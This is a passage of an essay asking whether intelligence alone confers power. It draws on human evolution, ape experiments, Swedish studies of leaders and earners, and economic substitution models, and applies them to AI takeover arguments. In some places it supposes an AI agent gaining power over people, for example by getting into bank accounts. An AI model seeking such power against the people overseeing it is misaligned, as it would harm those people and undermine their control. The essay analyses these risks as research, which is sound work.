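Pinker, a psychologist, starts from the fact that almost all food except fruit is part of some other organism, which is harmed by losing it. Animals therefore evolve speed or armour, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve ways round these defences. This takes many generations. Humans can invent a trap or a way of driving a herd within one lifetime, while their prey can respond only by evolving. John Tooby and Irven DeVore named this way of life the *cognitive niche*.

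Pinker's example is how the Yanomamö people hunt armadillos, which live in long burrows several feet underground. The hunters recognise an active burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They burn material from old termite nests at the entrance, see where smoke comes out and seal those exits. Then they put their ears to the ground and dig where they hear movement. Once, after they had dug several holes and found nothing, a man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at once. Pinker says the hunters had inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest.

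Boyd and his co-authors accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, reasoning about causes and working out what others think. But they argue that no one person is smart enough to discover everything needed to survive in even one habitat. Humans succeed because they learn from one another and so accumulate knowledge over generations, which Boyd and his co-authors call living in the *cultural niche*.

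The cognitive and cultural accounts overlap, since Pinker also thinks that language and cooperation make know-how more valuable. They disagree mainly about how well people understand the know-how they inherit. In the cognitive account, somebody works out why a tool is good and passes on the explanation. In the cultural account, people copy, modify and combine tools, and after enough generations they have one that works better than any of them could explain. In Fiji, for example, food taboos stop pregnant women from eating fish that are likely to contain toxins. The women share the taboos but give quite different reasons for them.

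Experiments with puzzle boxes also fit the cultural account. When an adult opens a box using some plainly unnecessary steps, children copy every step, whereas chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones. Copying everything can let people inherit a good bow design without knowing which of its features make it good, even though the chimpanzees seem cleverer in this experiment.

Copying by itself doesn't make a group better off, as Boyd and colleagues explain. Suppose someone who works out how to hunt gains 10 units of food but loses 3 to failed attempts, for a net gain of 7. The first person to copy a successful hunter gets nearly all 10. As copying spreads, more people copy other copiers, and more of what they learn is out of date because the herds have moved. Copying stops spreading when it also yields only 7, so the group does no better than when everyone worked things out alone.

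In these models, copying helps the group only if it also leads to better knowledge. This can happen when people work things out for themselves if that is easy and copy others if it is hard, make small improvements to what they inherit, or copy the most successful person they know. All of these take some intelligence, if only enough to tell a good hunter from a bad one.

### Franklin and Amundsen

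Boyd and his co-authors ask readers to imagine being stranded on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in November. To eat, they would have to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow, feel out its shape with a curved piece of antler and wait motionless, sometimes for hours, until a bit of down over the hole stirred. They would also need waterproof boots, a snow house and a lamp that burns seal fat.

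In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, sailed from Britain with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the expedition at King William Island. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for centuries, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". The sailors had two years to learn how to live there, but all 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, according to Boyd in *Culture*. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. According to Boyd and colleagues, he sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and drive dog sleds. His crew survived and completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

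Other factors complicate the comparison. Franklin's men may have had lead poisoning from their tinned food, which would have made them worse at hunting. There were also far more of them to feed than Amundsen's crew of six, in a place where the Inuit lived in small groups.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are better evidence, because they were at home. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed their older, more knowledgeable people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fish spears but couldn't work out how to make them, even though they badly needed these tools and their population was shrinking. About 40 years later, Inuit from Baffin Island brought the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population grew.

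So intelligence was not enough, either for well-equipped sailors over two years or for a whole community over 40 years. But both cases compare people with similar brains and different knowledge, so they show the effect of knowledge without isolating the effect of intelligence. Acquiring that knowledge also takes intelligence, since a chimpanzee could have spent two winters with the Netsilik without learning to sew a parka.

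### Testing toddlers and apes

If humans just had more general mental ability, they should outdo other apes by about the same margin at everything. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Testing each participant took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, and the social ones involved communicating, learning from others and understanding what others see or want. The table gives the percentage of correct responses overall and for some of the tasks.

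| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Combining quantities | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Finding a hidden reward from its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else do it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Understanding what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
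| Pointing to the cup with the reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and did about twice as well on social ones. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that the scores showed no general factor like *g*, and conclude that humans don't just have "more cerebral horsepower" than apes.

Much of the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social score comes from one skill, learning by watching. The score averages three scales, and the learning scale had only three trials. Without that scale, the lead falls from 38 points to about 20, which is still large. This fits the cultural account well, since that account depends most on learning by watching.

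The tie on physical tasks is less informative. According to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average. A ten-year-old child would presumably beat them easily at these tasks, though Herrmann and her co-authors would attribute that largely to what the child had learned from other people by then.

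The researchers also raise the possibility that humans may differ from other apes in a general ability to understand hidden causes, including other people's thoughts, because the children did better than both kinds of ape on the causal tasks that didn't involve handling a tool. A human ran every test, which could have put the apes at a disadvantage, but in earlier studies with the same social tasks it made no significant difference whether the apes dealt with a human or another ape.

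How much the experiment weakens the second premise depends on what "intelligence" means. It is evidence against the view that humans dominate other animals because they reason better about objects from birth. But in the broad sense, intelligence includes learning from others and reading their intentions. Yudkowsky defines it as whatever separates humans from mice, so the children's high social scores count as intelligence in his sense.

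### Alice and Bob

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks brought to him from across the oceans. Much intelligence went into making Bob powerful, but very little of it was his. He also benefits from far better coordination, since he has banks and instant messages while Alice has perhaps an occasional meeting of several tribes.

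Adding a chimpanzee to each setting shows what the comparison leaves out.

| | In the Stone Age | In a modern town |
|---|---|---|
| **Chimpanzee** | Finds food and shelter | Lives in a zoo |
| **Human** | Alice: little power | Bob: enormous power |

Comparing Alice with Bob shows that society makes a human far more powerful. It doesn't do this for the chimpanzee, who can't read, bargain or use a bank account. So a human mind adds little power in the Stone Age but a great deal in the town. Economists call two inputs *complements* when each is worth little without the other. Asking whether Bob's mind or his society "really" produced his power is like asking whether the length or the width of a field produced its area.

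The chimpanzee is also in the zoo because people put it there, and they might do the same to a very clever animal they feared. Bob's power depends partly on other people letting him buy things, vote and sign documents.

Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect an AI system with the abilities of one human to do much better alone than a Stone Age genius. She thinks that even with full access to modern society, an agent that was twice as clever would not produce technology that was twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his ability, among them.

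### Hands, throwing and sweat

Humans are not as feeble as Yudkowsky's soft animals. A gorilla could tear a person apart but can't throw a stone well, while a person can hurt an animal from a distance and run away. People are also among the best long-distance runners on Earth, because they cool themselves by sweating. A fit hunter can follow many animals until they collapse from heat. (Horses are harder to run down because they sweat too.)

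Hands matter even more. Pinker says fossils show that our ancestors had grasping hands and walked upright before their brains grew and before they made tools. With hands free to make and carry things, getting better at imagining tools became useful. A dolphin that had an idea for a spear could do nothing with the idea. Pinker also lists eating meat as a factor, since hunting animals takes more cleverness than gathering fruit, along with living in groups, where skills could spread.

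So the second premise is incomplete, because intelligence helped an animal that already had a suitable body and way of life. But hands alone don't explain our power either, since chimpanzees have them too. An unarmed person loses to a gorilla at close quarters, yet across species, strength has been a poor defence against animals that can make weapons and plan together.

### Clever animals with little power

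If more intelligence generally brought more power, smarter species should dominate less intelligent ones across the animal kingdom. Grace observes that elephants don't rule gnats and don't obviously control their surroundings any better than gnats do. This understates what elephants can do, since they can push over trees, but they can do that because of their weight, not their intelligence. Carlsmith similarly notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

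Range is a rough measure of a species' success, and intelligence doesn't reliably predict it. Before humans, the only land mammals to have crossed from Asia to Australia were rodents. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours but never spread beyond the milder parts of Europe and Asia. Octopuses are highly intelligent and have eight flexible arms, but most live alone and die soon after breeding, so their young have no parents to learn from.

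These examples don't refute the second premise, because a threshold could explain them. Heating water from 20 to 60 degrees doesn't make it any better at driving a steam engine, but boiling it does. Perhaps intelligence brings little power until a species can accumulate knowledge, and a great deal afterwards. If so, power doesn't rise smoothly with intelligence, and we can't extrapolate beyond humans from mice, chimpanzees and people. Humans are also the only species above the threshold, so it is hard to tell which of our many peculiarities got us there.

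### Why culture needs capable minds

Culture can't be a complete alternative to intelligence, because people have to learn and improve it. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* defends the cultural account but still gives individual learning and creativity a key role. Even the dinner fork went through a series of worse versions, and fairly weak intelligence, applied by many people over many generations, can produce things that no single genius could invent.

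Social learning also seems to require a minimum level of ability. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* reports that social learning becomes established only among agents of middling ability for the problems they face. Less able agents behave too unreliably to be worth copying, and the most able hardly need to copy. Its conclusion mentions similar evidence that cumulative culture appears only once individuals are good enough at solving problems. The result for the most able agents suggests that an agent far more able than humans may not depend on culture as we do. But what counts as "able" depends on how hard the problem is, and some problems may be hard for any agent.

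Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that hunter-gatherers first came to live with people they weren't related to, divide up work and move between camps, and that the mental abilities behind teaching and faithful copying evolved as adaptations to this life. If they are right, better brains were partly an effect of social life and not, as is usually assumed, its original cause. But large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous, so evolution would hardly have made human brains three times the size of other apes' unless they did something valuable, which could be learning from others.

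A new kind of mind might not have to build its own culture, because it could use ours. Amundsen needed only two winters to acquire skills that the Inuit had developed over centuries. Grace guesses that AI systems can extract information from humanity's accumulated knowledge more easily than people can, since so much of it is on the internet. She adds that some knowledge isn't written down. People pick it up from habits and customs, and factory owners benefit from knowledge that is built into their machines and may not be in any document.

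### From a species to a single agent

Human dominance over other animals supports the claim that intelligence is a separable source of power, if "intelligence" is used in its broad sense. In the same modern town, a human can learn to do far more than a chimpanzee can. Human dominance gives much weaker support to the claim that intelligence is sufficient for power. Our species became powerful without starting with tools or money, but it did start with hands and a social life, and it needed many generations. The evidence about individuals counts against sufficiency. Carlsmith thinks an uneducated human with no help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

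Humans overcame the advantages of stronger and faster animals, and this is the strongest support that the comparison between species gives to worries about AI. But they did it through intelligence and accumulated culture together, and mostly as groups. Chimpanzees have a large lead in intelligence over mice but no such culture, and that lead doesn't give them control over mice.

Anyone who extends this argument to a single AI agent has to show that the agent would be more like a species than like a castaway. Grace says that an agent won't achieve what a society can unless it works on the scale of a society. Many copies of one system might reach that scale, but one copy slightly smarter than a person would not. The agent would also need access to what people know and own, as Bob has, and people could refuse some of that access.

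The gap between AI systems and humans would also have to be of the right kind. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* says that AI systems could be much better than us at preserving and accumulating knowledge, but suggests that this matters less than the difference between humans, who do this, and chimpanzees, who hardly do it at all. If that ability was the one big step, an agent that is merely better at it may not have the advantage over us that we have over chimpanzees. But nobody could have described the last big step before it happened, so we can't rule out another.

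Vinding thinks the analogy also fails because chimpanzees can't understand human science or politics, while humans have concepts that would let them understand any future intelligence in physical and computational terms. But that understanding wouldn't necessarily protect humans, since someone can know exactly how a chess program chooses its moves and still lose to it every time. Carlsmith points to a more useful difference: chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can control much of how they build AI agents and what they allow those agents to do. He leaves open whether that control will be good enough.

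Finally, Pinker's explanation of our advantage over animals depends on animals being slow to respond. Mammoths couldn't invent a defence against spears, and evolving one would have taken thousands of years. People who discover that an AI agent is getting into their bank accounts can block its access the same afternoon. The agent would have a comparable advantage only if it could devise new methods much faster than people could notice and counter them.

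## What studies of leaders and high earners show

Psychologists and economists have studied whether a clever person gains more power than a dull one who lives in the same town and can read the same books, which comparing people with chimpanzees can't show. They give people intelligence tests and find out who goes on to lead, earn the most or win elections. The tests measure intelligence in the narrow sense. Leadership, income and office are stand-ins for power, and they don't always go together. For example, a heart surgeon may earn more than the minister who decides how many heart surgeons the country trains.

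### Intelligence, personality and height

*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined results from 151 separate samples. Leadership in this research can mean either becoming the leader of a group or leading one well. Its correlation with intelligence was 0.21, which rose to 0.27 after a correction for *range restriction*, a problem that arises when the people in a study are more alike than the general population. For example, companies rarely promote people who can't follow a balance sheet, so a study of managers leaves out much of the lower end of the intelligence scale. If the correlation is 0.3 in the whole population but managers vary in intelligence only half as much as everybody else, the correlation among managers will be about 0.16.

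Leadership correlated more strongly with how intelligent other people thought someone was than with that person's test scores. Groups may choose leaders who seem clever, or people may seem clever because they are already in charge. Test scores had a correlation of only 0.17 with ratings of leaders' effectiveness.

Timothy Judge had already led a similar review of personality in 2002, covering 73 samples, and he published one on height with Daniel Cable in 2004. The table compares the results of those two reviews with the result for intelligence.

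| Trait | Correlation with leadership |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.28 |
| Intelligence | 0.27 |
| Openness to experience | 0.24 |
| Emotional stability | 0.24 |
| Height (with becoming a leader) | 0.24 |
| Agreeableness | 0.08 |

Apart from agreeableness, these figures are too close together to rank, especially as the three reviews measured leadership and corrected their results slightly differently. Intelligence looks like one useful trait among several. The five personality traits together had a correlation of 0.48 with leadership, well above that of any single trait. According to *Great man or great myth*, another review, the link between leaders' traits and their effectiveness depends on how senior they are, what kind of organisation they work in and how researchers measure both traits and effectiveness, so a correlation based partly on groups of students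 may not hold for cabinet ministers.

People associate leadership with intelligence outside modern companies too. In 2020 the anthropologists Zachary Garfield, Kristen Syme and Edward Hagen published an analysis of about 1,200 passages from ethnographies of 59 mostly non-industrial societies. Across cultures, the passages commonly described leaders as intelligent and knowledgeable. But these descriptions reflect reputations rather than test scores, so here too the leaders may only have seemed clever.

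Very high intelligence may even be a handicap for leaders. The Psychologist reports on a study by Antonakis and others of 379 mid-level leaders at private companies in 30 countries. Their average IQ was 111, and ratings of their leadership rose with IQ up to about 120, then fell. The psychologist Dean Simonton had predicted something similar in 1985, arguing that followers have trouble understanding a leader who is much cleverer than they are. However, a group of 379 people with that average can't include many with an IQ above 140, so the study provides little evidence about the extremes. The ratings also measured what other people thought of the managers' style, not how much the managers achieved.

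### Chief executives and politicians in Sweden

The best evidence about people near the top comes from Sweden, where military service used to be compulsory for men. The army examined nearly all of them at about 18. A written test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial thinking and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each man and rated qualities such as emotional stability, initiative and willingness to take responsibility, which economists call *noncognitive ability*. Because the men were tested so young, later career success can't have raised their scores.

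In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched these records to the later careers of 1.3 million men, including about 26,000 who were chief executives at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (one with at least $1.3 billion in assets) had scored higher than 83 per cent of men on the cognitive test and 92 per cent on the noncognitive rating, and was taller than 74 per cent. Fewer than a fifth of these executives were in the top 5 per cent for cognitive ability, and as a group they scored slightly below doctors, lawyers and engineers.

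Patel suggested that extreme power might be more closely connected with height than with abstract intelligence. In reviews of ordinary leadership, the two connections are almost equally strong, but among Swedish chief executives the connection with intelligence is clearly stronger. Adams and colleagues calculated how well each trait predicted who would become a chief executive, and gave noncognitive ability 58 per cent of the weight, cognitive ability 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. Being 10 centimetres taller helped about as much as having 9 more IQ points. Patel could still be right about presidents and dictators, since hardly any have published test scores.

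Even a good combination of traits was far from enough to make a man the head of a large company. About 18,000 men in managerial careers had a better combination than the median head of a large company. For every man who ran a large company, there were more than 100 such men in lower management. The three traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies earned over the rest of the population.

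*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses records of more than 200,000 people who had stood for a Swedish municipal council or the national parliament. Men who stood and lost had slightly higher cognitive scores than the average man. Elected councillors scored higher than the losers, mayors higher than councillors, and members of parliament highest. Yet mayors probably have more power than ordinary members of parliament, despite their lower scores. Swedish municipalities run schools, childcare and elder care, and Swedes commonly see mayors as more influential.

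The next table converts these results to IQ points, counting 15 points for each standard deviation.

| Group (men only) | Cognitive score above average, in standard deviations | Roughly equivalent IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of small companies | 0.5 | 108 |
| Mayors | 0.68 | 110 |
| Members of parliament | 0.84 | 113 |
| Heads of large companies (median) | 0.95 | 114 |

Mayors had the same scores as chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees, though the mayors earned much less. Academic economists and political scientists scored higher than both groups on the cognitive test, but the army's psychologists gave them some of the lowest scores for leadership.

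These ratings weren't independent of intelligence. The psychologists knew how each man had done on the written test, and they assessed leadership only in men who had scored at least in the middle band. Dal Bó and colleagues report a correlation of 0.34 between the two scores. Some of the apparent effect of personality may therefore be an effect of intelligence, or of the psychologists favoring men they knew to be intelligent. The economists Erik Lindqvist and Roine Vestman, who used the same army data in 2011, also found that which ability matters more depends on the kind of success. Men with no job or very low earnings tended to lack noncognitive ability. Above the median, cognitive ability was the better predictor of earnings.

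### Whether ability levels off among top earners

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compares the test scores of 59,000 Swedish men at different wage levels. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of about 115. The best-paid 1 per cent scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay.

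Cognitive ability also plateaued at the top of the prestige scale, though less markedly. Accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament hold jobs that differ in prestige, but these differences are unrelated to their cognitive ability (Linköping University, 2023). Keuschnigg and his co-authors had expected a plateau because of family background and *cumulative advantage*, the tendency of early success to make later success easier. The University of Amsterdam (2023) adds that luck probably plays a major role, and that the study covered only men in Sweden and only cognitive skills.

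Finland also tested its conscripts, and Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found no plateau among them. The records covered 476,000 men, and the main analysis used their average earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. Men in the top 1 per cent of earners were, on average, at the 80th percentile of cognitive ability, compared with the 68th for men at the 90th percentile of earnings and about the 60th for men at the 80th. Average ability rose faster near the top. A constant correlation of a little over 0.4 would produce almost the same numbers, because the last few percentiles of a bell curve cover a much wider range of ability than the same number in the middle.

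Terviö could not explain why two neighbouring countries with such similar data differed, and called the analysis a very preliminary draft. Not all the Swedish evidence points to a plateau, though. Adams and colleagues found that, among chief executives, all three traits rose with pay in close to a straight line. Whether or not ability levels off, most top earners aren't exceptionally clever. In Finland, only 29 per cent of the top 1 per cent had the highest score on the army's nine-point scale.

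### Why the most powerful are rarely the cleverest

The earlier bell-curve illustration of Patel's puzzle assumed a correlation of 0.5 between intelligence and power, but the studies of leadership suggest it is nearer 0.3. At that figure, a person's expected intelligence is 0.3 times their power, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. About one person in 30,000 is at least four standard deviations above average in power. At four standard deviations, people would average only 1.2 standard deviations above average in intelligence, an IQ of 118, and about one in ten of them would be below average. In a country of ten million, more than a million people have an IQ higher than 118.

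Intelligence could produce this pattern and still be the largest single cause of power. At a correlation of 0.3, intelligence accounts for 9 per cent of the variation in power. If 20 unrelated causes, such as a loud voice, rich relatives or good health, shared the other 91 per cent equally, each would account for less than 5 per cent. The most powerful people would then tend to be moderately above average on nearly all of these causes. Likewise, people with an IQ of 160 would average only 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in power, so it is not surprising that some brilliant physicists run nothing larger than a laboratory.

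Under the same assumptions, though, someone with an IQ of 130 would be about 13 times as likely as someone with an IQ of 100 to reach the top one in 30,000.

The Swedish figures allow a rough check. The median head of a large company earns more than 99.9 per cent of the population, which is about 3.1 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.3, we would expect a cognitive score 0.93 standard deviations above average, and the actual figure is 0.95. Such a close match must be partly luck, since income isn't power and chief executives aren't typical of everyone who earns that much. But it suggests that these executives' modest scores are about what we should expect if intelligence has a real but moderate effect.

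### Family, schooling and trust

None of these correlations proves that intelligence causes power. Rich parents might pay for a school that raises their son's test score and later introduce him to someone who gives him a good job. He would then have both a high score and a good job, even if he didn't get the job because of his score.

Dal Bó and colleagues tested this by comparing Swedish politicians with their siblings. The elected politicians' lead over their siblings in cognitive ability was 70 per cent as large as their lead over the whole population, so family background can't explain most of it. Their fathers' incomes were also spread almost evenly across the national range, whereas doctors and heads of large companies were much more likely to have had well-paid fathers. Brothers can still differ in their health, friends or teachers, but these results don't fit the simplest explanation,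 that politicians owe their positions to privileged families.

Schooling is harder to account for. If clever people get more education, and education helps them reach high positions or pay, then comparing only people with equal education hides part of intelligence's effect. But ignoring intelligence overstates the effect of schooling. When Adams and colleagues added the three traits to their analysis of pay, the apparent effect of education shrank by about a third.

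People may also choose leaders for qualities that army tests don't measure, such as honesty. A company's owner may prefer an honest cousin to a more intelligent stranger. In Sweden, chief executives who were founders or heirs of their companies had about half a standard deviation less cognitive ability than chief executives of companies with no family in control. Adams and colleagues suggest that these families have few relatives to choose from, or that a relative's connections and early experience of business make up for lower cognitive ability.

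If owners and voters give power to people they trust, a low correlation between intelligence and power mostly reflects how they choose. Intelligence may still be useful to someone who already has the job. A cousin whom the board appointed for his honesty might do far better with another 20 IQ points.

### Whether humans differ enough to tell

Grace uses evidence of this kind against the idea that a more intelligent agent will end up in control. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She adds that elected representatives are only somewhat cleverer than other people, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. She says many people who become very successful through their cleverness do so by displaying it, as comedians and songwriters do. Engineers, she says, use theirs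 to make decisions and less often become rich and famous. She argues that if intelligence were so useful for strategy, using it should pay at least as well as displaying it.

She concludes that an agent with more intelligence need not overtake one with more money, allies and social standing. This is well supported as a description of people today, though some of her examples are weaker than others. Mensa's members have no common aim, so their lack of influence as a group proves little, and an extra $18,500 a year adds up to $740,000 over a 40-year career. Even a sum that large is consistent with her argument, which is that intelligence is not a dominant source of power.

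In the Swedish records, more than four fifths of the heads of large companies fell outside the top 5 per cent for cognitive ability, which means they had an IQ below about 125. This counts against the objection, made by a reader of her essay, that the very highest earners probably have IQs above 130, a range that studies seldom measure.

A more serious objection is that humans are too alike in intelligence for any such study to show what intelligence can do. Someone who studied only people with between £100 and £110 in the bank might conclude that money hardly affects how people live. Similarly, the range from a slow learner to a genius might be a small part of the range of possible minds. If so, luck and connections would decide most contests between humans, even if a much larger gap in intelligence would outweigh both.

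Grace anticipates this and answers with chess. She puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. With a gap that large, the weaker player can expect about one point from 100,000 games. She roughly estimates the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random at 400 to 2,800 points, so the human range isn't tiny compared with the gap between amateur and random play. Computers also took from the 1950s to 1997 to get from amateur to world-champion level. This is good evidence that people differ enormously in at least one demanding mental skill. But much of the gap between players comes from practice, so it doesn't measure how much people differ in intelligence. Patel's complaint about Go also applies to chess, since both players start with equal forces.

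Under the earlier assumptions, a correlation of 0.3 means that one standard deviation of everything else combined (luck, money, charm and so on) counts for as much as 3.2 standard deviations of intelligence. Someone two standard deviations below average in everything else would therefore need an IQ of about 195 to reach average power. Only one person in ten billion would score that high, and there are fewer than ten billion people. So the objection is correct that researchers studying humans could never observe intelligence making up for severe disadvantages, even if it can do so.

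By the same calculation, if the relationship continued in a straight line, an agent ten standard deviations above the human average in intelligence, and average in everything else, would be only three standard deviations above average in power. About one person in 740 is at least that powerful, or some 11 million people worldwide. But IQ scores have no clear meaning at ten standard deviations, and nobody knows whether the line stays straight. It might flatten, as in the Swedish wage data, or turn sharply upwards, as it may have done somewhere between apes and humans. The view that a superintelligent agent would overpower people with far more resources depends on a sharp upward turn, which the studies of leaders and earners don't show and couldn't rule out.

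### Clever people and clever countries

Patel accepts that intelligence has only a modest effect on one person's income, but thinks it matters much more for a whole country. He takes this from the economist Garett Jones's 2015 book *Hive Mind*, which argues that a nation's average IQ matters far more to its citizens than their own IQ does. Jones thinks people with higher scores tend to save more because they are more patient, cooperate more readily, and vote for policies that help markets work. They can also run production processes in which a single mistake ruins the product.

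A calculation shows how that last effect could work. Suppose making a computer chip takes 20 steps, each done by a different worker who gets it right 95 per cent of the time. Only 36 per cent of the chips will work. If every worker improves to 99 per cent, 82 per cent will. If only one worker improves, the share rises to about 37 per cent, so her employer has little reason to pay her much more. Most of the benefit of ability goes to groups that have a lot of it. Patel's own example is Trevithick, who died poor while Britain built an empire with many people like him.

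If Jones is right, studies of individuals miss much of what intelligence does, because the gains go to other people. His evidence from comparing countries is much weaker than the idea. Many such comparisons rely on national IQ figures that the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen began publishing in 2002. Their first collection covered 185 countries, but they had test results for only 81 and estimated the rest from neighbouring countries. Critics have shown that some of the results came from small, unrepresentative groups, and that a test designed in one culture may not measure the same thing in another.

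It is also unclear which way the cause runs, since richer countries can afford better schools, food and medicine, all of which can raise test scores. Average scores can change too fast for genes to explain. Terviö reports that the average score on the Finnish army's essentially unchanged test rose from 5.05 on the nine-point scale for men born in 1962 to 5.87 for those born in the mid-1970s, a gain of about 6 IQ points. International school tests use better samples than Lynn and Vanhanen did, but they measure schooling even more directly. Britain also had other advantages besides its inventors, including coal, colonies and a large navy.

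Jones also has evidence that doesn't depend on comparing countries. In 2008 he reviewed experiments at American universities using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together if they cooperate, but each is tempted to betray the other. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT entrance exam. This suggests that cleverer groups cooperate more easily. But universities with high SAT scores also tend to have richer students, and people who trust each other with a few dollars in a laboratory may not do so when competing to run a country.

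## Whether intelligence can replace other resources

Humans differ too little in intelligence for studies of leaders and earners to show whether a very large lead could make up for a lack of money, allies or office. Economists study a similar question when they ask how much a firm with plenty of workers but few machines can produce. The formula they use also makes the dispute about intelligence and power more exact.

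### Complements and substitutes

Let *I* be an agent's intelligence and *K* everything else that helps it get its way, such as money, tools, allies and office. (*K* takes over the job that *r* had in the earlier *P*(*i*, *r*).) Suppose the agent's power is

P = (0.5·K^r + 0.5·I^r)^(1/r)

Here *r* is a constant, at most 1, that sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists say the formula has a constant *elasticity of substitution* because that ease doesn't depend on how much of each input there is. The two 0.5s give the inputs equal weight.

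| | *r* = −1 | *r* close to 0 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I* = 1, *K* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *I* = 100, *K* = 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| *I* = 10,000, *K* = 1 | 1.9998 | 100 | 2,550 |
| *I* = 100, *K* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

When *r* is −1, intelligence and resources are complements. If the water engineer has only one digging crew, more intelligence hardly helps her mend more leaks once she knows where they all are, and her power can never exceed 2. A second crew (*K* = 2) would nearly double her power, to 3.92.

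When *r* is close to 0, power is the square root of the product of *K* and *I*. A hundredfold rise in intelligence brings a tenfold rise in power, and power can grow without limit. But an agent with no resources still has no power, because the product is zero.

With *r* at 0.5, intelligence and other resources are substitutes. The engineer can cleverly adjust valves and pressures to do much of what a crew would do. With no other resources, she still has a power of 25.

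People who think intelligence gives power in its own right are in effect claiming that *r* is above zero, while those who think it works only alongside other things are claiming that *r* is zero or below. Whether intelligence is a dominant source of power depends instead on the weights and on how large each side's advantage is. Because the weights here are equal, an agent with *I* at 100 and *K* at 1 has as much power as one with *I* at 1 and *K* at 100, whatever *r* is.

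The formula illustrates the question but doesn't settle it. Nobody has measured *r* for power, and it may differ between engineering and politics. "A hundred times as intelligent" has no agreed meaning either, since IQ scores only rank people. *K* also combines crews, friends and bank balances, which can't always replace one another. *K* is never quite zero for a working mind, because a mind needs a body or a computer to run on. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, gives the hypothetical example of a small data centre sent to the middle of the Amazon jungle, where it could do nothing of interest. It would have no electricity to run on.

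### Intelligence saturation

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, the neuroscientist Kording and the economist Marinescu (2025) apply a formula of this kind to the whole economy. They divide production into a physical part, which needs bodies and machines on site, and an intelligence part, which people or AI systems can do remotely. In their main scenario the two are complements, with *r* at about −0.67. If the physical part stays fixed, each addition of intelligence then raises output by less than the one before, and output levels off. They call this *intelligence saturation*. In Penn Today, Kording gives the example of moving a pile of books. A more intelligent person might do it faster, but moving the books with human hands still takes some minimum time.

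Kording and Marinescu had no direct measurement of *r*, so they took the figure from research on how easily American manufacturers can replace workers with machines. They reasoned that machines are more like the physical input and workers more like the intelligence input. But factory workers also do physical work, such as lifting and welding, so the figure may not apply to intelligence.

The height of the ceiling also depends heavily on the parameter values. They give the physical part a weight of 0.2, which they chose for illustration. If both inputs, and so output, start at 1, unlimited intelligence could raise output to about 11 with *r* at −0.67. With *r* at −1, the lowest value they try, the limit is 5. With *r* at −0.1, the highest value in the same comparison, it is nearly 10 million. Output has a limit in all three economies, but in the last one the limit would not be noticeable for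 a very long time. They also simulate an economy with *r* at 0.25, which has no ceiling.

They cite several findings as evidence of saturation. The psychologist Lewis Terman followed children with IQs above 140, who did reasonably well in life but were not all great successes. His study rejected two future Nobel prize winners because their scores were too low. The number of researchers has risen while each one's contribution to economic growth has fallen. Computers and the internet added at most about one percentage point a year to growth, far less than the rise in computing power might suggest. In an American survey from late 2024, generative AI saved 1.4 per cent of working time across the whole population.

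These findings show diminishing returns, which is a weaker claim than a ceiling on power. Returns diminish in every column of the table. With *r* at 0.5, raising intelligence from 1 to 2 adds 0.46 to power and raising it from 100 to 101 adds only 0.27, yet power can still grow without limit. Showing a ceiling would require evidence that returns fall towards zero. Adding researchers is also different from having cleverer ones, and AI systems have improved a great deal since 2024.

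### What thinking has to wait for

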